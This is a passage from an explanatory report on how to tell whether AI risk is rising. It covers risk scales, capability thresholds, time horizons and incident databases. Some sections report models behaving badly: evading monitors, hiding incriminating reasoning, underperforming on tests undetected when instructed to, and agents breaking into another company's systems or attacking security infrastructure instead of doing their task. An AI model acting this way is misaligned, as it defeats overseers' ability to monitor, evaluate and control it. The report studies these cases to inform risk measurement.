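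Averages are less reliable. Suppose an analyst tracks three worrying behaviors that are all at Level 2 in the first year. In the second year, two fall to Level 1 and the third rises to Level 3, so the average falls from 2 to 1.67. But the consistent pattern of Level 3 might be far worse than the isolated cases of Level 2, so another analyst might number the three levels 1, 2 and 10. With those numbers, the average rises from 2 to 4. Both numberings preserve the order of the levels, and the scale gives no reason to prefer either one.

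The median, or middle value, falls from Level 2 to Level 1 under both numberings, which is why Stevens allows it. But it doesn't show that one behavior got worse. It is more informative to report that two behaviors went down and one went up, without saying whether the set as a whole went up or down.

Stevens accepted averages of ordinal data, which he thought often led to "fruitful results", but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. This may be tolerable for exam grades, but one step on a scale of AI dangers could be hundreds of times larger than another.

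AI developers and researchers often use such scales without saying how large the steps are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a developer that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a risk score from 1 to 64 without clearly explaining how it sets the component scores. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, criticizes a similar method in engineering, where making a hazard easier to detect lowers the score even though the hazard is unchanged. Tests of AI models often omit severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their distinctions. If a model fails less often but its failures become more serious,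 most of these benchmarks would show an improvement.

Risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency category and a severity category into a priority such as "medium" or "high", can also get the direction wrong. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices do especially badly when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks seem to fit this pattern, since they range from everyday chatbot errors to catastrophes.

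Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, about fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills 10 pounds of fuel once a week. The other spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, but the severity of the small spills counts as negligible, so the matrix rates them "medium" and the weekly spill "high". If a factory repaired the weekly leak and the smaller, more frequent one started, its rating would improve from high to medium while its fuel loss rose more than fivefold.

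Coarse categories can also hide a change or exaggerate it. If the top frequency category begins at ten incidents a year, a rise from 11 to 500 leaves the rating unchanged, while a rise from 9 to 11 moves it up a category.

Krisper concludes that people should use ranges of real quantities instead of risk matrices. That works for fuel, which someone can weigh, but for an AI catastrophe the ranges would come from the same disputed judgments as the point probabilities. They would at least make the uncertainty visible. Cox's abstract more mildly recommends using risk matrices with caution and carefully explaining the judgments built into them.

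### The missing size

Even a correct direction can mislead people about what matters most. If one risk doubles from 0.001% to 0.002% and another falls from 10% to 9%, an indicator of direction shows the first getting worse and the second getting better. But the second risk changed 1,000 times as much in percentage points, and it is still 4,500 times as large as the first. Mengesha and colleagues likewise warn that their categories don't show the scale of the harm, and that people should always read them together with the underlying estimates.

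People make this mistake even when the numbers are available. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* reports that both laypeople and health professionals find treatments more convincing when they see the benefit as a relative reduction, such as 50%, than as an absolute reduction.

In 1995, letters to British doctors and media reports warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. According to *Words or numbers?*, many women stopped taking the pill, which led to many unwanted pregnancies and abortions. The warnings were right about the direction, but the increase was only 0.014 percentage points. If the letters had said the risk rose from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000, doctors and patients could have weighed it against the risk of an unwanted pregnancy.

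## What does it show when an AI model crosses a capability threshold?

A rising test score indicates which way AI risk is moving, but not how large it is. AI developers try to give a rough idea of the size by deciding in advance which abilities would be dangerous enough to require new safeguards. When a model reaches one of these capability thresholds, the developer usually announces it, so outsiders can count and date the crossings. A crossing shows that the developer believes its model has gained the ability. It is weaker evidence about risk, which also depends on who can use the model, how the model behaves and how well the safeguards work.

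### From an ability to a safeguard

A developer's safety framework links a dangerous ability to tests, a tier, and the safeguards that the tier requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two tiers, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

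In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal.

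Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) adds a safety margin. The company works out how a model could cause severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model would need to do so. Because full assessments happen only at intervals, it also sets alert thresholds, which should warn staff if a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment. After an alert, staff judge how close the model is to that level. If they think it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may change the alert threshold. Changing thresholds this way is sensible for a test program, but it makes alert counts hard to compare from one year to the next.

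Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems with enough access and cunning to sabotage the company's work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. The last concerns automated research, and Anthropic defines it partly by a rate of change. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 per year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

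Anthropic has also loosened the link between a crossing and the response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A crossing at Anthropic therefore no longer automatically requires the full response that the company thinks would keep the risk low.

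The thresholds also differ from company to company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm that would result, so a model could be rated High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's level. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests for the ability. A Claude model that hacked as well as OpenAI's best would cross no cyber threshold at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds of any kind in only nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Adding up crossings across the industry would mix different kinds of events and miss some entirely.

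### What companies have declared

The table lists seven declarations by the three companies. The 2025 entries come from Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent. (A system card is a document about a model's tests and safeguards.)

| Date | Model | Ability | What the company declared |
|---|---|---|---|
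| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Helping people with basic training make weapons such as biological ones | Could not rule it out |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Cyberattacks | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Biological and chemical, High | Treated as High without definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks, High | Treated as High as a precaution |
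| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Automating entry-level AI research | Not reached, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks, Critical | Could not rule it out |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks, Critical | Reached |

Only the last entry states plainly that a model reached a threshold. In several of the others, the company applied safeguards because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means the date of a crossing depends partly on the tests. A company may be unable to rule out an ability because its model has improved, because its tests have become too easy to separate strong models from dangerous ones, or both. When Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6, it concluded that the model was below the threshold for automated research, but acknowledged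 that the assessments needed to confirm this were more subjective than it would like.

Astra is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the possible crossing the day after staff reached that conclusion, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it 25 days later. Some of the evidence was ambiguous. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test in which models turn known software flaws into working attacks. But OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws published after the model's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

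OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 hardest realistic challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks worked on real browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top difficulty class. OpenAI's definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Whether Astra meets it depends on how many systems count as "many" and how well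 defended they must be to count as "hardened", and another company's experts might have decided differently. Astra is clearly a much better hacker than its predecessor, whether or not it meets the definition.

A model that crosses a capability threshold in one field may not have crossed the thresholds in others. Astra scored 78% on a test of fixing bugs in real research experiments, below the score that OpenAI takes as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement.

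The announcement had consequences. On August 7, OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company had also paused some training for two weeks, mostly because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an earlier hacking test. So it is hard to say how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold and how much to embarrassment over the break-in.

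### Why more ability need not mean more risk

Astra's release shows that several things besides ability can change at once. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests from people using tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in, with security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers had access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills.

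One change went the other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra is therefore more capable, better behaved in tests and harder to monitor than its predecessor. Whether risk rose or fell overall depends on how someone weighs these changes, and the good behavior is weaker evidence of safety if monitoring has become less reliable at revealing bad behavior.

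We can draw a firmer conclusion when a model lacks an ability. A model that can't find software flaws won't cause a disaster by exploiting them, whatever its goals and whoever is using it. Anthropic's policy uses this reasoning. When it first becomes plausible that a model could sabotage the company's work, the argument that it won't may be fairly simple and rely heavily on what the model can't do. As models improve, the company expects to need evidence about their behavior, monitoring and access restrictions.

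METR tested an argument of this kind in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing their own goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. It gave much less credit to the safeguards or to training the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made METR think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

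This makes capability tests more important than one would expect, given how many other things influence risk. If a risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, each improvement in ability removes some of that protection, and the risk will rise unless another protection improves to replace it. A reader of METR's review could therefore know the likely direction of the risk without knowing its level. This inference depends on the other protections being weak, so it would no longer hold if a company could show that its models behave well even when they have the ability and the opportunity to do harm.

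### What the frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to immature science.

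Threshold crossings have two main weaknesses as an indicator. Companies rarely give numerical thresholds, instead using words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Outsiders can't check a claim that a model has or hasn't crossed such a threshold, or tell whether the company would have reached the same verdict a year earlier.

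The other weakness is that ten of the twelve barely track risk factors outside the model. Attackers may invent better software for directing a model, or find new ways around its safeguards, while the model stays the same. A given model is also more dangerous to a hospital with old computers than to one with new computers. These factors don't change the model's test scores, so a company that watches only the scores will miss changes in the risk.

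The grades apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Some of the documents have also changed since they were graded. Under its new version, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do and how often related incidents have occurred when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. This takes more outside evidence into account, but it has a drawback that the December assessment had already pointed out. If every company measures its model's risk against its competitors' models, they could all lower their standards together, and each could claim that it had added little risk.

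### Markers between the thresholds

A threshold gives very little information until a model is near it. Someone who knows only that no model has crossed it can't tell a year of rapid progress from a year of none, and by the time one does cross it, it may be too late to prepare. Two proposals add earlier markers.

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, proposed dividing a dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model needs first. These would be grouped into zones by their distance from the final ability, and a company would tell a government AI safety institute more as its models moved into zones closer to that ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use a similar scheme in which a "yellow line" gives early warning before the "red line" of an intolerable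 risk. A model past the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve much the same purpose. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" for less severe risks that may appear earlier.

Extra markers show movement sooner, but only if models develop the dangerous ability in the expected order. Suppose researchers believe that a model must learn to plan a laboratory experiment before it can correct a failed one. A model that first learned to correct failed experiments, from published accounts of failures, would pass the final marker while still appearing to be in an early zone. The markers also form an ordinal scale, so passing two of four doesn't mean that a model is halfway to the dangerous ability.

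METR's time horizon measures capability on a continuous scale instead of in steps. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour can complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself needs.

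In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. According to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The one-hour and 27-hour figures shouldn't be treated as a single trend, because the 27 hours were measured on a new and harder set of tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months would turn one hour into about 47 hours over those 20 months, while a rise from one hour to 27 implies doubling every 4.2 months. Progress was very fast at either rate, and the change of tasks could not plausibly have made a fall look like such a large rise.

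METR's time horizon is a much better measure of direction than a threshold. It shows whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and it lets people write down an expected path in advance. Without such a forecast, they can learn little from an ordinary threshold crossing. But the measure is becoming harder to maintain. Once a model succeeds at nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. METR then needs longer tasks, and a skilled person has to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes. Much long work, such as choosing a good research question, also has no answer that a computer can check. Models may be less capable at the messier work that fills a researcher's week than at METR's new tasks, which do have checkable answers, although METR finds that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks as well.

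The time horizon has no known danger threshold either. The risk of losing control of AI might become serious at 30 hours or at 3,000. A model that fails half the time may be useless for one harmful purpose but good enough for another, for example if an attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once.

### One yardstick for every company

A shared measure of ability would be useful if companies agreed to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed such an agreement on November 30, 2026, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

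Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next (in practice, it predicts pieces of words). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct words. If each correct word gets a probability of 1/4, perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely words. If one correct word gets 1/2 and the next gets 1/8, the geometric mean is still 1/4, so perplexity is still 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

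The measure is continuous, doesn't require skilled people to spend days on test tasks, and can't be maxed out by better models as quickly as an exam can. But companies would have to use the same text and keep it out of training, since a model that had memorized the passage would get a misleadingly good score.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. A model can learn to write software or break into networks this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would leave this route open, and the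 indicator would stay flat while the model's abilities grew. This seems a serious objection to using perplexity alone, but a less serious one if companies also test what models can actually do.

Companies can also deliberately lower a capability score for good reasons. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. The filtering worked, but for a company worried about break-ins, the relevant change is the 48-point rise from the previous model.

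Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, in November. Anterola and colleagues note that anyone who has a model's weights can train it further and remove its safety features. Some users could therefore try to restore the missing skill, and the 81% may understate what the model can do after further training. A score can also mislead if a model does badly on purpose. When OpenAI's researchers instructed Astra to do this on tests, it was able to avoid detection, so a falling score is reassuring only if people know why it fell.

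### Turning a score into a probability

A company that wants to know whether a test score is dangerous needs to connect it to harm. Risk managers do this by using the score as a key risk indicator. They choose a way in which harm could happen, estimate how likely and how costly it is without AI, and then estimate how a given score would change those figures. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as

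expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to hold companies' data for ransom. To succeed, they must get into the network (a 50% chance), then spread through it (40%), and finally disable the backups (10%). The chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2%. If each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

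Then a new AI model comes out, and experts judge from its score on a hacking test that it will raise the chance of disabling the backups from 10% to 15% and the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,500. The chance of success rises to 3% and the expected harm rises by $25 million a year, to $45 million. This estimate assumes the company sells access to the public. To account for other types of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the AI-enabled harm by a factor that is below 1 if only trusted customers get access and can be above 1 if anyone can download the weights. With invented factors of 0.2 and 2, the same model would add $5 million or $50 million.

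Ability and risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose the next model is more capable and would double the added harm under public access, from $25 million to $50 million. If the company gives it only to trusted customers, the added harm will instead fall to $10 million.

Estimating harm from a test score also brings back the dispute over the level of risk. The experts relied on judgment to get from a test score to a 15% chance of disabling the backups, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative. They estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the central estimate. If AI increased cybercrime by 1%, the added harm could be anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion a year within that range. The direction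 and the percentage would be the same at either end, but a government deciding how much to spend on defense would want to know which figure was closer.

The evidence about ability is also thin. Each model made so few attempts that a newer model can score worse than an older one by chance, which may explain the one reversal in the results. A company that put such scores straight into the formula would report that risk was falling.

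For automated research, Anterola and colleagues measure the usual rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend, rather than estimating harm. This is close to Anthropic's own test, which is whether the pace has doubled, and they argue that it covers the language of all three companies. It requires a good measure of progress but no theory of how a catastrophe would happen. For biological weapons, they do try to calculate harm, but find too little evidence to set a number. A company can still report that its model has become better at biology, and can tighten its safeguards as a precaution, but it has no sound way to calculate how much danger the improvement adds.

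## Do rising incident counts mean rising risk?

Incident records, unlike capability tests, describe cases where something has already gone wrong, and the number of records grows every year. Stanford HAI's figures for the AI Incident Database rose 55% from 2024 to 2025. The OECD monitor recorded an average of 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, according to the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

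Incident counts can rise because AI is becoming more dangerous, because people are using it more, or because they are reporting a larger share of the harm. Researchers who have tried to separate these causes mostly find that use has grown faster than harm. If they are right, AI is becoming safer per use, even though total harm is growing. Their evidence is fairly good for driverless cars, weaker for chatbots, and too limited to show whether the risk from crimes committed with AI is rising or falling.

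### How a harm becomes an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that an AI system caused it, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the report has to enter the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If an American chatbot shocks a user, the case will probably pass all six filters, especially if the conversation goes viral. If a credit-scoring model penalizes everyone in certain postcodes, in a country where nobody reports on it in English, the harm may not even be noticed.

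The effects of the filters multiply. If each of the six filters let through 80% of cases, 26% would reach the database. If each let through 90%, 53% would reach it, and the count would double without any change in the harm.

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these people submit cases they happen to read about, so the count could rise simply because a few of them set up automatic news alerts. The editors also keep adding incidents to past years (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025), so a comparison between two years can change depending on when someone makes it.

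The OECD monitor relies on software instead. It receives news events from a service called Event Registry, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that these probably represent only a subset of all incidents. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Because the software groups articles within a four-day window, a death in March, a lawsuit in June and a trial the next year can be counted as three incidents.

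Duplicates and general articles about a problem can badly distort a trend in incident counts. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

An entry can also stand for one victim or for thousands. In the AI Incident Database, the same search found 12 entries for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these instances came from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of suicidal thoughts.

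OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts 14 themes by whether their share of coverage is rising or falling. Shares are less sensitive than counts to a general rise in interest in AI, but they are easy to misread. If total coverage doubles while one theme falls from 20% to 15% of it, that theme still gets 50% more coverage than before.

### Driverless cars as a test

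Reporting laws can remove several of these filters, but few such laws cover AI. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific reporting duties only in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York. The two American laws cover a handful of leading developers and require reports only of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Driverless cars are an exception, because every company that tests them on California's public roads must report collisions within ten days and state each year how many miles its cars have driven.

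Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the California figures to test what a press-based database can show. They borrowed their approach from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies couldn't count infections accurately, but they could classify an outbreak as emerging, accelerating or declining, and choose measures to match. For AI, the paper defines six phases:

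1. no known incidents
2. rare incidents
3. rapid expansion
4. a persistently high rate that safeguards haven't reduced ("endemic and unmitigated")
5. a persistent but lower rate that safeguards are containing ("endemic and mitigated")
6. rare incidents under effective control

The method adjusts the counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention. If only a fifth of a month's incidents usually reach the database by the time of the analysis, the method multiplies that month's count by five. To adjust for exposure, it divides by a measure of use, such as miles driven. To adjust for media attention, it uses Google searches to estimate how many reports public interest would produce. A simple rule then assigns a phase based on how high the resulting figure is and whether it is rising. For cars, Abraham and colleagues had mileage data for only four years and judged that bursts of media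 attention were too short to need correcting, so the phases are based mostly on counts.

They applied the rule separately to the database's driverless-car incidents and to California's collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 13 of 85 months (15.3%), compared with the 8 (9.7%) expected by chance. (The paper's dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months.) The monthly counts were also only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199.

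The comparison was somewhat unfair to the database. It had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the two counts could not match in those months. The database also covers other states and includes Teslas whose drivers were supposed to supervise them.

But these differences don't explain what happened after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in October 2023. Cruise suspended its service, and its reported collisions in California fell from six to eight a month to almost none. The press-based series recorded more incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, but an analyst who relied on the press would have had no sign that one of the largest fleets had stopped operating.

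Abraham and colleagues also divided the database's incidents by California's miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the count stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile fell. They take this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents. However, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. With only 39 incidents in four years, even a real improvement would be hard to detect.

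Official crash reports provide far more cases. Mengesha and colleagues used the reports that the US road safety regulator requires nationwide. The number of reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

The 2025 mileage is the weakest part of this comparison. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from announcements by Waymo, the largest operator, and from Waymo's share of the industry, which they took as the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. Using 49% would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% would give about 7.5. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate fell, though by an uncertain amount. Total crashes still nearly doubled, but some of the driverless miles replaced human driving, which also causes crashes.

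Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics should inform a panel of experts, who would then declare the phase. To show how a panel might reason, they use the database's reports to pick out Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion and Cruise's withdrawal. Their reasoning is plausible, but they had also analyzed the official figures, so it doesn't show that experts without those figures would have picked the same events.

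### Deepfakes and the choice of denominator

No regulator counts deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. As a stand-in for exposure, Abraham and colleagues counted the stars, or public bookmarks, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake programs. They halved each star's weight every two years because old programs fall out of use. After adjusting 296 incidents for this measure and for Google searches, they found that the risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. The raw count did not surge until 2023.

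They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs appear to date from 2023, too late to have caused a jump in March 2022. The date of the jump is also uncertain. Other settings move the main break to September 2021 or February 2022, and a finer division of the data puts the start of the high-risk period in January 2023.

The finer division also changes the result for the most recent period. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, but the adjusted risk fell almost to its long-run average because the programs had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether this was a real improvement or whether stars just grew faster than incidents. Stars measure interest in free programs, so a fraudster who pays for a commercial face-swapping service doesn't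 add to the count.

Even the phase since March 2022 is ambiguous. The six-phase rule labels it "endemic mitigated", but the paper's main text uses a simpler rule and calls it "endemic unmitigated", because Abraham and colleagues found no evidence that any measure had produced a lasting reduction in risk. These labels have nearly opposite meanings for a government deciding whether to act. The incident count is more informative here. Incidents rose from fewer than one a month before March 2022 to an average of 6.5 a month afterwards, and press attention would have to have grown enormously to explain that rise by itself.

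People may also take such labels more seriously than the evidence justifies. In early 2026, a blog post by the AI Incident Database described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported this description as the finding of a study.

### Four trajectories

Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler scheme that compares only two periods. The analyst writes a precise question about who is at risk of what, then estimates total harm and exposure in each period. The result is one of four trajectories.

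| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the present strategy |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, the question is "unclassifiable". When an estimate's plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst has to abstain.

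Mengesha and colleagues' main example is US conversations in which someone seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They wanted to estimate in how many of these the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No source counts these conversations, so they combined several. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published figures on how its models respond in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. They assumed that other chatbots and their users were similar to ChatGPT and its users.

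| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations that went badly (total harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.67 |
| Share that went badly (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The last division in the paper, 3/1.7 = 0.55, is upside down. Dividing 3 by 1.7 gives about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had become more harmful per conversation. The correct division is 1.67/3 = 0.56, which supports the paper's conclusion that they had become less harmful per conversation.

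The trajectory is "mitigating", even though 1.6 million more conversations went badly than in the year before. Exposure tripled, and the share that went badly did not fall enough to offset that. The share would have had to fall to 20% to keep the total at 2.4 million.

Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad responses. The fall in harm per exposure is therefore just the improvement OpenAI reported for its own models, averaged over the year. If other chatbots improved less, the true fall was smaller. This matters more for 2025 than for 2024 because ChatGPT's share of chatbot use was shrinking. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, may have behaved differently.

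Yearly totals can also hide a turning point, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that US chatbots had about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. On their assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went badly in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). In July 2025, when use had already grown and the share of bad responses was still 60%, the number was well over 100,000. The yearly total was therefore higher in 2025 than in 2024, even though the weekly number had fallen far below its peak by December.

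To show how certain the classification is, Mengesha and colleagues let each estimate vary at random, mostly within a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. Harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the random draws and rises in about 14%. They assign the difference, about 68%, to a definite answer and split it between "mitigating" (falling) and "escalating" (rising) in proportion to the draws for each. The rest goes to "unclassifiable". The published weights are 58.6% for mitigating, 9.8% for escalating and 31.6% for unclassifiable.

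These weights depend heavily on factors that the analysts chose by rough judgment. If the harm estimates could be off by a factor of 3 instead of 2, the same calculation would give about 49% for unclassifiable and 39% for mitigating. On the other hand, the random draws treat all errors as independent, but some real errors, such as a wrong figure for the share of users in distress, would affect both years equally and cancel out.

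### When the denominator is a criminal's secret

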